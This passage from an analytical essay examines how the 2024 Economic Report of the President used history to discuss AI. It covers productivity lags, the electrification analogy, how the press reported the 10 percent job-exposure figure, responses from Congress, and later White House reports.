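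Comparing industries comes closer to isolating AI's effect. Çakır Melek and Miller compared each industry's productivity growth with the share of its firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Productivity tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster in industries where that share was ten points higher. But AI use accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in growth between industries, and fast-growing industries may have more money to spend on AI.

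AI use explained almost none of the differences in how much each industry added to the national acceleration. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which uses more AI. A few industries produced most of the overall gain, which could mean that AI is still spreading from its first users, as computers once did, or that the gain has little to do with AI.

Evidence from individual firms supports a version of the J-curve. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Firms that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and their stocks of half-finished goods grew. Older firms lost the most, and about a third of their losses came from abandoning established ways of managing production. Firms that had adopted AI before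 2017 later grew faster, but this result excludes adopters that failed. The early losses support the view that new technologies bring real delays as well as mismeasurement.

Office software may cause less disruption. Fortune (2026) cites a London School of Economics study in which AI saved workers in some professions up to a day a week. But the saved time raises measured productivity only if workers produce more or employers pay for fewer hours.

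### Past forecasts about jobs

The Council is also skeptical of forecasts that machines will leave people without work. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would work no more than 15 hours a week. Figure 7-4 shows that employed Americans aged 25 to 54 worked about 40 hours a week from 1976 to 2022, and that by 2022 the share of this age group with jobs was near its highest level. The chart leaves out the earlier decline in working hours and the growth of retirement. Keynes's century ends in 2030, and a drop to 15 hours by then is very unlikely.

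Citing David Autor (2015), the Council says past forecasters mostly erred by expecting machines to replace workers, when machines more often made workers more valuable. More than 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but this figure does not show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones. The Council also warns that AI may affect workers differently from earlier automation because it can perform additional tasks. Past errors are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of mass unemployment, but because AI may be different, they do not show that such forecasts will be wrong again.

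A week after the chapter came out, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, published *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. In it, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that workers' bargaining power matters more than technology. They blame slow wage growth since 1979 on weaker unions, a declining minimum wage and policies that allowed high unemployment. Their best example is the late 1990s, when productivity accelerated and wages still rose for most workers because unemployment was low. This is good evidence that rapid technological change need not hurt workers, though the internet did not do the same tasks as AI. They accept that AI could turn out differently.

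The 2026 figures only partly fit their argument. Marketplace reports that wages were not keeping up with inflation despite strong productivity growth, which is what weak bargaining power would produce. But layoffs were low, and Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, suggested that wages were lagging partly because few people were changing jobs.

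## How the chapter was received and used

Reporters treated the chapter as news about jobs. CNN received the analysis before the report came out, and Egan's story, *10% of US workers are in jobs most exposed to artificial intelligence*, led with the share of workers who face the greatest risk of disruption. Axios and Fox Business put the same figure in their headlines, *10% of workers are vulnerable to AI, advisers tell Biden* and *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI*. None of the three stories mentions factory electrification, the productivity lag or the idea of a general-purpose technology.

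### The job figures in the press

The Council of Economic Advisers reached the 10 percent figure in two steps. It started with O*NET, a Department of Labor database that records how important various activities are to each occupation. It then used the Pew Research Center's list of 16 activities with high exposure to AI. For each occupation, the Council compared the average importance of those 16 activities with that of all the others, and counted the top quarter of occupations as highly exposed. Those occupations employed about 20 percent of full-time, year-round workers.

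The second step was meant to separate workers whom AI might replace from workers whom it might help. O*NET also rates how difficult each activity is in a given job, on a seven-point scale. On the scale for checking compliance with rules, reviewing forms for completeness is a 1, evaluating a complicated insurance claim is a 4, and ruling on a complicated court motion is a 6. The Council reasoned that machines replace people most cheaply where the work is simple, so it split the exposed occupations by difficulty, which it calls performance requirements. It describes the dividing line as the average in its text and as the median in the notes to its charts. Half of the exposed workers, or 10 percent of all workers, were in the less difficult occupations.

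| Group | In highly exposed occupations | In highly exposed occupations with low performance requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 19% | 9% |
| Women | 20% | 12% |
| Less than high school | 11% | 9% |
| High school graduates | 17% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

The headlines do not clearly distinguish the 20 percent of workers in highly exposed occupations from the 10 percent whose occupations also had low performance requirements. CNN's applies "most exposed" to the 10 percent. Egan also writes that workers with less education are especially exposed. By the Council's definition, college graduates were more exposed, and less-educated workers stood out only in the group that also had low performance requirements. Axios reports that 20 percent of workers are in exposed jobs and that "10% of them" have low performance requirements, which a reader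 could take to mean 2 percent of all workers. Fox Business explains the relation correctly in its story but not in its headline.

A larger problem is that the totals depend on the Council's choice of cutoff. Counting the top third of occupations instead of the top quarter would have produced a higher figure. The Council says so in a footnote, and it warns that its method does not show how widespread the effects on the labor market will be. It has more confidence in the comparisons between groups, which changed little when it moved the cutoff. The reporters did include another of its warnings, that the 10 percent will not inevitably lose their jobs.

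A little of the chapter's history reached the public through its pages on labor. Egan and Fox Business both repeat the Council's example of airline pilots, who still have jobs after a century of autopilots. Fox Business also quotes a sentence that mentions "the historical analysis given earlier in the chapter", but the Council was referring to the supply of and demand for educated workers, not to factories.

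### Bernstein's use of history

Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council, told CNN that it was wrong to begin by assuming that AI would displace workers on a massive scale, because "that's not the history of technology in the workplace." His argument is the same as the chapter's argument about failed job forecasts, but he left out its warning that AI may be different.

Bernstein also cited social media as a reason to act early on AI, saying that governments had "underattended to" developments there and would not repeat the mistake. The chapter had given no such example. On inequality, he said that society has as much of it as "policymakers are willing to accept." That is close to the view of Bivens and Zipperer at the Economic Policy Institute, where Bernstein had been a founding member of the staff union.

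Bernstein was more guarded about productivity. In July 2023, according to Semafor's *Biden's economic adviser says people only care if AI displaces white-collar workers* (2023), he likened AI to past technological advances but said that "nobody knows" how it will affect productivity. In early 2025, soon after leaving office, he appeared on a podcast from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The host asked how AI was affecting productivity and how it might do so later. Bernstein called the chapter "very strong" because it set out what one would need to examine to answer the question. But he described AI as the thing "we say most about but know least about", and turned to whether it would replace workers or make them more productive. He did not mention electricity or the delay before computers' effects appeared in productivity statistics, though both were relevant to the question.

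### Readers who took up the historical argument

The few published reactions to the passages on factories and productivity are friendly. One is a notice about the report from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR 2024), whose scholars the Council had cited. It lists Timothy Bresnahan's work on how general-purpose technologies lead to complementary inventions and Erik Brynjolfsson's on how productivity grows when such a technology arrives. The notice shows that the institute valued the citations, but it contains no assessment of how well the Council used the research. It does not list Paul David, also of Stanford, although his work is the best-known source of the comparison between computers and electric motors.

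Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who blogs about technology and innovation, went further in May 2024. He agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and computers, and added the internet to the list. He wrote that two centuries of experience show that such technologies require large, often unmeasured investments and "a fundamental rethinking of the organization of production itself", so their effects come well after they are accepted. He had written about the same idea in 2019, so the chapter probably confirmed a view he already held. His post summarizes the Council's argument without testing it against the history of any particular technology.

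No economic historian appears to have published a critique of the electrification paragraph, even though some of its details are open to challenge. One likely reason is that the paragraph is short and contains no new research. A scholar who disagrees with the standard account of electrification would argue with David or Devine, as Fiszbein and colleagues did, rather than with a White House summary. The lack of published criticism is therefore weak evidence that historians approve of the paragraph.

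### The response in Congress

The Joint Economic Committee, made up of senators and representatives, responds to the president's report each year. In 2024 its Democratic and Republican members wrote separate responses, both dated June 17. Both responses discuss AI at some length, but neither addresses the Council's account of electrification or its argument about the productivity lag.

In the Joint Economic Committee's *The 2024 Joint Economic Report* (2024), the Democrats use history to argue that technological change "from the advent of the dishwasher to the introduction of the internet" has not destroyed overall employment, though it has made some jobs obsolete. Their main example is night flying. Pilots once earned extra for flying at night because it was dangerous. Better cockpit displays, engines and air traffic control made it safer, more pilots could do it, and the extra pay gradually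 disappeared. The Democrats expect something similar as more people learn to use AI. The example is a useful addition to the Council's history because it shows how a technology can reduce the pay for a skill without eliminating the job.

The Democrats' account of productivity in the 1990s leaves out the delay between investment in computers and the resulting gains. They attribute the fast growth of the late 1990s to that decade's public and private investment in computers, together with low unemployment and low inflation, and they expect AI to produce gains in the same way. The omission matters for policy because their readers would expect investment in AI to pay off within a few years, rather than being prepared to wait as the Council's readers would be.

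Two of the Democrats' claims are wrong or probably wrong. They write that AI could increase global output by 7 percent "each year", which would nearly double it in a decade. The number matches a Goldman Sachs estimate, which the White House later listed correctly as a total increase of 7 percent after ten years. If that was the source, the Democrats turned a one-time increase in the level of output into permanently faster growth. They also say that Congress passed the National Defense Education Act after the Soviet Union launched the first crewed space flight, and they recommend a similar effort in response to China's progress in AI. But Congress passed the act in 1958, three years before the first crewed flight. It was responding to the 1957 launch of Sputnik, a satellite with no one aboard.

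The Republicans on the Joint Economic Committee were interested in AI mostly as a way to reduce the national debt. In *The 2024 Joint Economic Report* (2024), they argue that AI will raise growth directly and also help the government cut waste and find outdated rules. Their estimate of the direct effect comes from a study in which a 1 percent increase in AI patents was associated with a rise of 0.002 to 0.004 percentage points in the growth rate of output per person. They multiply this by 100 to conclude that doubling the number of patents would add 0.2 to 0.4 points. That is a long extrapolation from a small change, and patents are only a rough measure of how much firms use AI.

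The history in the Republican chapter on AI is about regulation. Its central case is British Columbia, which cut regulatory requirements by 36 percent after 2001 and, according to the research the Republicans cite, grew about one percentage point a year faster. They conclude that Congress should not make inventors seek permission before offering new AI products. That conflicts with the Council's call for early rules to promote competition, but the Republicans don't address the Council's reasons. They cite the 2018 and 2019 editions of the *Economic Report of the President*, which the first Trump administration published, to support their case against regulation.

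### Later White House economists

The Council of Economic Advisers continued the chapter's work on jobs in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had required the Council to study the technology's effects on the labor market, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The Council again compared old predictions of mass unemployment with employment data. Gilbert + Tobin took this to mean that the Council expected AI to benefit the labor market overall, but a record of failed predictions cannot support that claim. In a notice on the American Economic Association's website, the Council promised to keep tracking employment and earnings in "AI-exposed" and "potentially AI-vulnerable" occupations.

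After the change of administration in January 2025, White House economists still looked to the 1990s but drew different lessons. In October 2025 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser and then a candidate to lead the Federal Reserve, said that the gains from AI had already arrived. According to Axios' *Trump's economic adviser* (2025), Hassett praised Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, for seeing that rising productivity allowed low unemployment without higher interest rates. He thought the Federal Reserve had a similar opportunity in 2025, and he saw little risk of a bubble in AI investment "because the productivity gains are so high." The 1990s are a poor precedent for that last claim, because technology stocks crashed in 2000 even though the productivity gains were real.

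Three months later the Council of Economic Advisers, now under Trump, took a more patient view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) accepts that productivity gains from AI will lag. It attributes much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, which dates the delay more clearly than the 2024 chapter did. For this history it cites a 2004 lecture by Roger Ferguson and William Wascher of the Federal Reserve rather than the 2024 chapter, so the resemblance between the two accounts probably comes from economists' shared knowledge of the period.

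The January paper's main historical comparison is with the Industrial Revolution. The "Great Divergence" of the title is the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's term for the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council asks whether AI could cause a second one, and compares countries by AI investment, model performance and adoption rates. The Council had used history in 2024 to explain why American firms might take a long time to benefit from AI, but in 2026 it used history to argue that the United States had to stay ahead of other countries.

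The paper became chapter 5 of the 2026 *Economic Report of the President*, with much of its text unchanged. There the White House quotes Solow's remark about computers and concludes that, because total factor productivity responds late, it is better to follow earlier signs such as research spending and the revenues of AI companies. But these figures measure what firms spend on AI and what AI companies earn, and both can rise quickly in a boom that later disappoints.

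The White House calculates that AI-related investment raised output at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, which it likens to the scale of 19th-century railroad building. It adds that this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. But it acknowledges in a footnote that the 1.3 percent reflects investment alone, before any gain in productivity.

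On jobs, the 2026 chapter resembles the 2024 one. The White House says that steam power, electricity, computers and the internet ultimately led to more employment and higher earnings, and it repeats the earlier chapter's point about jobs created since 1940. It adds Jevons' paradox, named for an economist who observed in 1865 that using coal more efficiently increased total demand for it. Demand for labor could rise in the same way if AI makes workers more productive, the savings lower prices, and customers buy so much more that employers need additional workers. The chapter's own figures for agriculture show that this doesn't always happen. Farming fell from 43 percent of American employment in 1860 to 1.2 percent in 2015 because people did not buy enough additional food to keep farm workers employed, and the new jobs appeared in other industries.

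The White House also reports early evidence on AI exposure from researchers who used their own measures. One study found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations such as programming and customer service, while another found no link between exposure and unemployment. The result for programmers does not fit well with the Council's 2024 rule for identifying the jobs most at risk, because programming is difficult work, although beginners may do the simpler parts.

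The 2026 chapter is more explicit than its predecessor about where historical comparisons might fail. The White House sets aside artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do all the intellectual work people can, because it would lead to "absolutely explosive growth" and a very different world. The chapter covers only "specialized" AI, which the White House says includes ChatGPT, though in 2024 the Council emphasized how adaptable such models are. The White House acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google are trying to build general intelligence or something beyond it. It also says AI could break the historical pattern of rising employment if it comes to work as independently as people do, or if it greatly raises productivity without creating new demand for labor.
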